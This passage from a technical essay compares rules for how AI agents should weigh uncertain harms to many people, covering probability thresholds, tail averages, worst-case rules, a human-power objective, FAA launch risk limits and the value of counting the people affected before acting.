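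Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends ignoring small probabilities by appeal to the limits of what we can know. This argument is more persuasive when there is little evidence for the estimate. An agent can hardly have evidence that distinguishes a probability of 10⁻²⁹ from one of 10⁻³², but a company with records of a billion restarts can estimate a one-in-ten-million risk quite well.

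Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail* recommends that AI agents use both a bounded utility function and a probability cut-off, partly to keep people from exploiting them with improbable offers.

### How the agent groups outcomes

Before comparing probabilities with a threshold, an agent has to decide what counts as one outcome. Suppose an outage is certain to happen and is equally likely to harm any number of people from one to a million. Each exact number has a one in a million chance, so an agent with Buffon's threshold would ignore all of them and treat the outage as harmless. If it grouped the numbers into bands of a thousand, each band would have a one in a thousand chance and would count, but if it used bands of 50, each would fall below the threshold and be ignored.

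The same problem arises when a risk is divided among several causes. An agent may count a one in 5,000 risk of deleting a database if its records list a single fault, but ignore the risk if they list ten separate faults that each carry a one in 50,000 risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that every rule for ignoring improbable states depends in this way on how we describe the world.

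Kosonen discusses treating outcomes of equal utility as a single outcome, which solves the problem of the ten faults but not the outage. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes merging neighboring outcomes before applying the threshold. This works for the outage, but it can bring back the improbable catastrophes that the threshold was meant to exclude. Suppose an agent merges a one in 20,000 chance of harming 8 billion people with a one in 10,000 chance of harming a million. The merged group is above Buffon's threshold, so the agent no longer ignores the chance of harming 8 billion.

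Barrington adds that an agent becomes indifferent to everything about the cases it ignores. It treats a one in 20,000 risk the same as a one in a billion risk, and ten victims the same as ten billion. It therefore has no reason to take a precaution, even one that loses no points. A designer can fix that by using the ignored cases to break ties, but the agent would still refuse a precaution that would lose it a hundredth of a point.

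Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful rule called tail discounting. The agent ranks an action's outcomes from best to worst, sets aside a small fraction at each end, and averages the rest. It uses the ignored outcomes only to break ties. This rule doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides outcomes, so it handles the outage correctly.

Tail discounting satisfies Background Independence, because adding the same harm to every outcome raises every option's average equally. But Wilkinson raises another objection to such views, about facts the agent has yet to learn. Suppose an agent ignores the best and worst outcomes, up to a probability of one in 10,000 at each end. It can harm one person for certain or take a one in 20,000 chance of harming 8 billion. Its penalty also includes some harm it can't affect, which is equally likely to be any amount from zero to a million units and is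 independent of its choice.

| What the agent knows about the other harm | Penalty for harming one person | Penalty for the remote risk |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly b units | b + 1 | b |
| It is between 0 and a million units | 500,001 | about 500,025 |

The agent would take the remote risk if it knew the exact amount of the other harm, whatever that amount was. While it is uncertain about the amount, it prefers to harm one person. The agent ignores a fraction of the probability at the bad end, and the remote catastrophe takes up half of that fraction. It therefore ignores less of the other harm, and the average harm across the remaining outcomes rises.

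Wilkinson calls this the Indology Objection and imagines a researcher who spends years studying the ancient Indus Valley, even though the research can only lead to a conclusion the researcher already knows. He proves that every view that respects stochastic dominance, accepts Background Independence and rejects fanaticism has this problem for some kind of uncertainty. Measuring from a baseline removes uncertainty about the ancient world, but not about harm that all the available actions would cause, such as when any restart would disturb an unknown number of people.

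Ignoring small probabilities can also make an agent's plans inconsistent. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, and there is a 40% chance that an engineer will ask it to fix a service. An automatic fix has a two in 10,000 chance of harming a million people, and a manual fix is certain to harm 50. If the engineer asks, the agent compares expected harms of 200 and 50 and chooses the manual fix. Before the engineer asks, however, the chance of disaster from planning an automatic fix is only 0.8 in 10,000. The agent ignores that chance and compares a penalty of zero for the automatic fix with one of 20 for the manual fix. It would therefore give up some task reward to commit itself to an automatic fix that it would reject once the engineer asked.

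Kosonen considers exploitation of this kind perhaps the most serious problem for ignoring small probabilities, and tail discounting is also vulnerable to it. Unbounded expected utility has a similar weakness, but only with prospects whose expected value is infinite. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for discounting either leads to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or produces circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't avoid this problem.

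### Small risks that add up

A company might deploy ten million copies of an agent, each with an independent one in ten million chance of harming 1,000 people. The chance of at least one accident is 63%, and the expected number of victims is 1,000. Every copy would ignore its own risk if it used Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, but not if it used Monton's, which is much lower.

An expected total penalty would not necessarily prevent the accident either. Each copy's share of the expected harm is only 0.0001 units, so it would accept the risk if a precaution would lower its score by more than that. If each accident would harm a billion people, however, the expected total penalty would be 100 points per copy, and most copies would take precautions or refuse the task. A copy that ignores such small probabilities still takes no precautions, even though there is a 63% chance of a billion victims.

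Small risks can also add up across people. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person but likely to hit someone. If each person may ignore the small risk to themselves, everyone prefers the excitement of the shot. The same problem can arise with a penalty if the agent discards small probabilities before adding up the harm. Suppose an update gives each of 100 million users an independent one in a million chance of losing an account. About 100 people will lose one, but an agent that checks each user's risk against Condorcet's threshold gets a total of zero. It should combine the users' risks first, which shows that some harm is almost certain.

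Ignoring small probabilities doesn't solve the problem of many copies, because each copy considers only its own action. Kosonen discusses the example of an asteroid that many defense systems could try to stop. Each system has a negligible chance of success, but together they would probably succeed. In the reply Kosonen considers, defenders of ignoring small probabilities can say that each operator should consider whether the whole group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference.

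The drawback is that what one agent should do then depends on how many others face the same choice, even if they are far away and their risks are independent. An operator should do nothing if it has the only defense system, but should act if it has one of many. Kosonen suggests that this may be worse than the dependence on distant events that fanatical views must accept, because for those views the problem arises only when the distant events are correlated with the choice.

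The reply is more convincing for a company's AI agents than for strangers with separate asteroid defenses. The copies run the same program, and the company is responsible for what they do together, so it makes sense to apply the threshold to the policy that all ten million follow. The company still has to decide which actions to group together. If it considers each day separately, and each copy's one-in-ten-million risk is spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of an accident on any day is about one in 11,000, which is low enough for the whole company to ignore under Buffon's threshold.

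### How language models weigh numbers

A designer who has a language model judge harms may get a flattening curve without choosing one. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicited models' preferences between quantities of various things, including human lives, and fitted a logarithmic curve for each. The researchers used these curves to calculate exchange rates, and found that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. But the researchers chose the logarithmic form, so the fitted curves don't establish that the models' concern for additional lives flattens in that way.

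The way researchers ask the question can change the shape of the curve. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, and fitted the ratings as a power of the amount. An exponent of 1 means that the ratings rise in proportion to the money. When nine models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. When two of those models rated all the amounts together, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98.

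If models rated harm to people in the same way, an exponent of 0.2 would make the rating for harming 10,000 people only 2.5 times as severe as the rating for harming 100, while an exponent of 0.98 would make it about 91 times as severe. A penalty built from separate ratings could therefore encourage gambles on catastrophe even more strongly than a square-root penalty does.

The models' choices showed much less curvature than their separate ratings. When Marks and Vollberg offered the models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, five of the nine took the gamble in at least 94% of the trials in which it had the higher expected value. A model's separate ratings of harm may therefore be a poor predictor of the risks it would take.

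## Worst-case rules, tail averages and combined limits

Capping or flattening a penalty makes an agent too willing to gamble with large crowds. A designer can instead give bad cases more weight than their probabilities alone would. This stops the gambles, but it also makes the agent more sensitive to unlikely catastrophes, the problem caps were meant to solve.

### The worst case

Alamdari and colleagues include the most cautious rule of this kind among their formulas. Instead of a probability-weighted sum over the possible value functions, the agent's extra reward at the end of its task is

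α₂ · min V(s′)

where the minimum covers every V with a probability above zero. They suggest that this may help to avoid rare disasters.

The paper's example is a grid on which each agent plays with a doll and leaves it for the next agent. An agent loses a point for every step, and α₂ is 10. With the ordinary weighted sum, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case formula, it leaves the doll where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. With the variant that counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would leave one of the others worse off.

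Suppose five agents enter a corridor at steps 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, and each is equally likely to want the doll next. If the doll is at step 2, the average walk is 3.2 steps and the longest is 12. If it is at step 7, the average rises to 5.8 and the longest falls to 7. Step 7 is better under the worst-case formula, and would still be better if the agent at step 14 had only a one in a million chance of coming next, or if forty more agents entered at step 3.

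Another formula in the paper protects whoever is worst off by multiplying each agent's expected return by that agent's caring coefficient and taking the lowest result. This uses the probabilities but still ignores how many agents are badly off. The coefficients work as intended when returns are negative, as in the doll example, because an agent with a higher coefficient is more likely to have the lowest result and so to be protected. When returns are positive, that agent is less likely to have the lowest result, so the acting agent can pay less attention to someone it is supposed to care about more.

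The worst case depends on the number of people only if each V stands for the combined value of everyone present. The worst case is then usually the largest crowd the agent can't rule out.

### One gamble under several rules

Less extreme rules use more of the distribution. A tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. A probability limit forbids any action with more than a set chance of harming more than a set number of people. A distributionally robust penalty is the highest expected total across all the probability distributions the designer considers plausible.

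The table applies these rules to an action that has a 99% chance of affecting 10 people and a 1% chance of affecting a million. Each person affected loses 1 unit.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Median total | 10 |
| Expected total | 10,009.9 |
| Robust, if the unlikely case has a chance of 0.1% to 5% | 50,009.5 |
| Average of the worst 5% of cases | 200,008 |
| Average of the worst 1% of cases | 1,000,000 |
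| Worst case | 1,000,000 |

Each penalty is also the number of people the agent would harm for certain to avoid this gamble. An agent that minimizes the average of the worst 1% of outcomes would rather harm 999,999 people for certain than take a 1% chance of harming a million.

A probability limit only permits or forbids an action. The agent can go ahead if the limit is a 1% chance of harming more than 1,000 people, but not if the limit is 0.5%. Both answers would be the same if the unlikely case affected 8 billion people instead of a million. But a probability limit still works when the expected total is infinite. For example, a restart with a tail exponent of 0.7 and a minimum of one person has a 1% chance of disturbing more than about 720 people.

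A tail average is infinite whenever the mean is infinite. With an exponent of 1.1, the average of the worst 1% is finite but 66 times the mean. An agent with records of 500 restarts would have to estimate that average from the worst five.

The robust penalty and the tail average are closely related. If the designer considers every distribution that makes no case more than 20 times as likely as the agent's estimate, the 1% case can have a probability of up to 20%. The robust penalty is then 200,008, the same as the average of the worst 5%. But the reasons for caution differ. The robust penalty reflects uncertainty about the probabilities, so it can fall as evidence comes in. If records show that the chance is 1%, the robust penalty drops to 10,009.9, while the tail average stays at 200,008.

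### What extra caution costs

Suppose a service has 10,000 users and an agent can install either of two updates. Update A gives each user an independent 5% risk of losing their account. Update B has a 1% chance of deleting every account and otherwise does no harm. B lowers each user's risk from 5% to 1% and the expected number of lost accounts from 500 to 100. But in the worst 1% of cases, an average of about 560 accounts are lost under A and 10,000 under B, so an agent that minimizes this tail average chooses A. A square-root penalty has the opposite fault, since it can prefer a gamble that raises everyone's risk.

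A tail average can also make an agent change its mind. Suppose an agent minimizes the average harm in the worst 1% of cases, and there is a 10% chance that an engineer will ask it for a fix. An automatic fix has a 1% chance of harming 300 people, and a manual fix is certain to harm 50. Before the engineer asks, a plan to use the automatic fix has only a 0.1% chance of harming 300 people, so its tail average is 30, compared with 50 for the manual fix. The agent therefore plans to use the automatic fix. Once the engineer asks, the tail average of the automatic fix rises to 300 while that of the manual fix stays at 50, so the agent switches to the manual fix.

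The larger problem is paralysis. With a penalty of 1 point per person harmed, a one in ten million chance of harming all 8 billion people carries an expected penalty of 800 points, which already blocks a task worth 100 points. Averaging over the worst 1% of outcomes raises the penalty to 80,000 points. The chance of harming everyone that is large enough to cancel the task's value then falls from one in 80 million under the expected penalty to one in 8 billion under the tail average. Under a worst-case rule, any chance above zero blocks the task.

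If doing nothing has no penalty, an agent that judges options by their worst case never acts unless it can rule out a catastrophe. If every option, including inaction, could end in the same catastrophe, the agent ranks them all equally, so it gives no value to a precaution that makes the catastrophe a thousand times less likely.

A designer can combine a tail average with a cap on the harm counted in each case. With a cap of 1,000, the one in ten million chance of harming everyone adds only 0.01 points to the average of the worst 1%, so it no longer blocks the task. The agent also stops preferring a 1% chance of harming 10,000 people to harming 100 for certain, because the two penalties are now 1,000 and 100. But the cap still removes differences between very large harms, so a 10% chance of harming 1,000 people and a 10% chance of harming 8 billion both have a penalty of 1,000.

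### An objective based on human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that includes several kinds of caution. The AI system estimates how many different goals each person could attain and tries to protect that ability, which the paper calls power. It doesn't try to learn what people want. The paper measures power in bits, so a person who can reliably choose among k goals has log₂ k bits. Goals the person would attain only some of the time count for less.

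If Iₕ is the power of person h, the aggregate at one moment is

P = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξIₕ)

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. Two more parameters come in when the system considers time and uncertainty. A higher η makes it more averse to moments when P is low, and a higher ρ makes it more averse to uncertainty. For a single moment, maximizing the full objective means minimizing

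E[ (Σₕ 2^(−ξIₕ))^(ηρ) ]

This is an expected sum of individual terms, raised to a power. Each person's term is 1 if they have no choice and approaches zero as their power grows.

If n people each have the same power I, the sum is n · 2^(−ξI), and so

P = ξI − log₂ n

The quantity inside the expectation is then n^(ηρ) · 2^(−ξηρI). It grows with the number of people, n, and is exactly proportional to n when ηρ is 1. The objective therefore behaves like a total rather than an average, which would be the same for ten people as for a million.

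Suppose there is a 99% chance that the agent's model contains 10 people and a 1% chance that it contains a million, and that all of them lose every choice. The table shows how many people would have to lose every choice for certain for the result to be equally bad.

| ηρ | Equally bad certain number |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 172 |
| 1 | 10,009.9 |
| 1.1 | about 15,200 |
| 2 | about 100,000 |

The 2026 paper requires η and ρ to be positive but doesn't fix their product, so a designer could choose anything from a flattening curve to something close to a worst-case rule. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version, takes ordinary expectations and requires η to be above 1. In its experiment, η was 1.1 and a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a human. The experiment included only one human, so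 the result can't show how the exponent works with many people.

The exponent matters less if the model includes everyone. If 8 billion people each have 10 bits of power and a million of them lose it all, an exponent of 1.1 makes the loss only about 0.6% worse than proportional treatment would. Those million people's terms are small compared with the sum for everyone else, so the curve is nearly straight over that range.

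Gains to several people can also outweigh one person's loss. With ξ at 1, no gain to one other person who starts with two goals to choose from can make up for taking away somebody's last choice between two goals. But three such people can make up for it if each goes from two goals to four, because the sum falls from 2 to 1.75. Heitzig and Potham prove that a higher ξ protects the individual against gains to more people, up to 2^ξ − 1 of them if each starts with two goals (one bit). By that formula, ξ would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last choice against gains to everyone else alive.

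No individual's term can exceed 1, so the objective limits how much one person's loss can count, but it doesn't limit how many people can be in the sum. The logarithm doesn't help, because the system applies it after taking the expectation. The objective is therefore fanatical about the number of people, like an expected total penalty.

Adding people always counts as a loss. Under one of the paper's axioms, adding a person leaves P unchanged only as that person's power approaches infinity, so adding anyone with finite power lowers P. In population ethics terms, the critical level is infinite. If the population doubles and everyone keeps the same power, P falls by one bit.

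The formal model avoids some of the consequences by using a fixed set of humans. But if a designer let people enter the sum at birth and leave it at death, the system could raise P by preventing births or causing deaths. Heitzig and Potham don't work through cases where the population changes. They say only that in very large settings, problems of population ethics and of who counts as human are likely to arise, as they do in welfare theory.

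An appendix suggests using the measure as a constraint instead. The system would help its user with any task as long as aggregate human power is not expected to fall in the long run. This removes the need to set an exchange rate between task reward and human power. But if the sum included newborns, each doubling of the population would require everyone else's gains to make up for the lost bit, or the system might have no permissible action left.

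### Limits on total and individual risk

American rules for commercial rocket launches use constraints in this way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets an operator launch only if the risk to the public is below several limits at once. The current limits are in *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

| Risk from one launch | Limit |
|---|---|
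| Expected casualties among the public | 0.0001 |
| Any one person's chance of becoming a casualty | 1 in a million |
| Chance that dangerous debris hits an aircraft | 1 in a million |

The first two limits exclude workers at neighboring launch sites, whose own limits are twice as high for expected casualties and ten times as high for individual risk. The limit on expected casualties also excludes people in aircraft.

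The individual limit is stricter when fewer than 100 people face equal risk, and the limit on total expected casualties is stricter when more than 100 do. If only one person is at risk, the total limit would allow a one in 10,000 chance of injury, but the individual limit reduces it to one in a million. If 10,000 people are at risk, the individual limit alone would allow 0.01 expected casualties, but the total limit allows only 0.0001. Neither limit is an average, so an operator can't satisfy them by counting more people who face no danger.

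A similar pair of limits would help an agent choose between the two updates for 10,000 users. Update A puts each user at a 5% risk, which exceeds both an individual limit of 2% and a collective limit of 200 expected losses. Update B meets both limits. If the number of users is uncertain but each faces the same risk whatever the number, the agent can check the collective limit by multiplying that risk by the expected number of users.

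The two limits don't distinguish a one in 10,000 chance of one casualty from a one in 10 million chance of a thousand. The FAA therefore has a separate requirement for disasters. One way to meet it is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. Like a tail average, this figure covers only the cases in which something has gone wrong, so making the failure less likely doesn't reduce it. An operator can instead use a system that aborts the flight, or show that the vehicle is reliable enough. The operator must also design the abort limits to avoid aborting when that would endanger the public more than continuing, much as an agent's designer has to check that stopping is safe.

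### Curves for accidents of different sizes

FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), a guidance document, describes another way to examine disasters, the risk profile, which plots the probability of N or more casualties against N. If it plots annual frequency instead of probability, it is usually called a frequency-number curve. The area under a risk profile equals the expected number of casualties, and the profile also shows how much of that number comes from large accidents.

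The guidance gives an example based on 12,644 fatal accidents involving small aircraft between 1982 and 2019. Only 117 of them killed anyone on the ground, and the average was about 0.01 ground deaths per accident. A launch operator may be able to satisfy the FAA by showing that its own curve for casualties after a failure is at least ten times lower than the small-aircraft curve at every N.

A limit on the whole curve can reject an action with lower expected harm than one it allows. Suppose a designer requires that, for every n, the chance of harming n or more people be at most 10% divided by n. One action has a 0.11% chance of harming 100 people and otherwise harms nobody. It fails because the limit for 100 people is 0.1%. Another has a 9% chance of harming one person, a 0.9% chance of harming 10 and a 0.1% chance of harming 100. It passes at every n, although its expected harm is 0.28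 people, compared with 0.11 for the first action.

This limit is also a power law with an exponent of 1. If an action's curve followed it exactly and had no upper end, the expected harm would be infinite. Even if the curve stopped at 8 billion people, the expected harm would be about 2.3 people, compared with 0.1 for an action that had a 10% chance of harming one person. A designer who wants to keep the expected total low needs a steeper curve or a separate limit on the total.

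### What the launch limits leave out

The FAA's launch rules avoid fanaticism by restricting which harms an operator has to consider. The calculation of expected casualties covers particular physical hazards, such as debris, toxic gas and blast waves, and the disaster requirement covers only reasonably foreseeable failures. Without these restrictions, the limit on expected casualties could stop every launch, because a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ of harming 8 billion people at once would exceed it.

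The guidance also allows a form of rounding down. Operators should simulate at least 300 failed flights for each interval of a flight and separate results below a hundredth of the limit from larger ones. If the larger ones make up less than 0.3% of the sample, the disaster limit counts as satisfied without further calculation. But if two in every thousand failed flights came down on a crowd and caused ten casualties each, the average would be 0.02 casualties per failure, 20 times the limit of 0.001, and the flight would still pass this test. For results that need the full calculation, the FAA adds a margin for error because a few large samples sometimes account for most of the average.

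The limits apply to each launch, so they don't restrict the total risk over a year. A thousand launches at the limit would have 0.1 expected casualties, and somebody exposed to a hundred of them could face a risk of almost one in 10,000. A rolling limit can address this for some risks, but Head (2026) reports in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy* that the agency has dropped one intended to protect aircraft as launches become more frequent. The total risk allowed also depends on what counts as one operation. An earlier FAA rule combined the risks from three hazards into a single expected number of casualties but set separate limits for launch and reentry, so a mission with both can use two allowances.

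Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes proposals published on November 9 and open for comment until December 9. One concerns a separate limit of 0.01 expected casualties after certain failures. Some applicants calculated one figure for aborted flights and another for flights that had strayed too far, while others calculated only one. The FAA proposes using a single average over both outcomes.

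Whether the limit applies to the average or to each outcome separately can decide whether a design passes. Suppose 90% of failures of some kind end in an abort with 0.002 expected casualties, and 10% end in a stray flight with 0.05. The average is 0.0068, which is within the limit, but the stray-flight figure is five times the limit.

Another proposal would let operators skip a casualty calculation for a vehicle's uncontrolled reentry from orbit if they can show that it will break into small enough pieces. Jspace News reports that this would save each applicant about 60 hours of engineering work. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* that a broader overhaul of licensing is due in 2027.

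Limits on harm work best alongside a penalty. An AI agent that only has to stay below a limit gains nothing by reducing harm further, so it may cause as much harm as the limit allows for a slightly higher task reward. A small penalty on expected harm below the limit gives it a reason to cause less.

### When to count first

An agent can sometimes find out the number before choosing, by looking at usage records, querying a directory or asking the engineer who runs the service. This is worth doing only if the answer could change what the agent does and the expected improvement outweighs the time and resources it takes.

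In the same gamble, there is a 99% chance that 10 people are affected and a 1% chance that a million are. The task is worth 100 points, and the penalty is 1 point per person harmed. Without counting, an agent that uses the expected total penalty refuses the task and scores zero. If it could learn the exact number first, it would accept the task at 10 people, scoring 90, and refuse at a million, scoring zero. Its expected score would then be 0.99 × 90 = 89.1, so counting is worth up to 89.1 points.

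| Penalty | Expected score without counting | Expected score with counting | Value of counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 0 (refuses) | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Expected total, capped at 1,000 in each case | 80.1 (acts) | 89.1 | 9 |
| Expected average | 99 (acts) | 99 | 0 |

An agent penalized for average harm has no reason to count those affected, because the average is 1 unit whichever number is right. The cap reduces the value of counting by about nine tenths. A designer who relies on an agent to investigate before acting should therefore avoid a penalty that makes the findings irrelevant.

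Counting the people affected can also let an agent act when a tail-average penalty would otherwise stop it. An agent that plans to count and then act only if the number is 10 will never harm more than 10 people. The average of the worst 1% falls from a million to 10, and the expected score after the penalty is 89.

These figures are for a check that is always accurate. Suppose instead that the check is always right when ten people are affected, but also reports ten in 10% of the cases where a million are. A report of ten then still leaves about a one in a thousand chance of a million. The expected penalty is about 1,000 points, so the agent refuses anyway. The check is useful only if it misses fewer than about 0.9% of the million-person cases, and this limit gets lower as the possible number of people rises.

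A small trial is another way to find out how many people use the service. If the agent can first restart the service for a random 0.1% of its users, a million-person service will produce about a thousand interruptions and a ten-person service almost none. The 1% chance that the service is large adds 10 points of expected harm (1% of 1,000), so the expected score is about 79. A trial on 1% of users would add 100 points of expected harm, which is more than the information is worth.

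The points lost by counting users can also be spread over many actions. Counting isn't worthwhile for one restart if it loses the agent 500 points. But if the component's number of users is fixed and the agent will restart it six times, the combined benefit of counting is about 535 points.

Asking a person introduces delay and human error. Heitzig and Potham analyze a robot that waits for a human to order one of two actions and can ask the human to confirm the order. In their example, the human makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. Under their formula, the discounted chance of getting the intended action is 89.1% with no confirmation, 96.4% with one and 95.8% with two, so the robot should ask once. A second request adds more delay and another chance for the human to reject a correct order by mistake.
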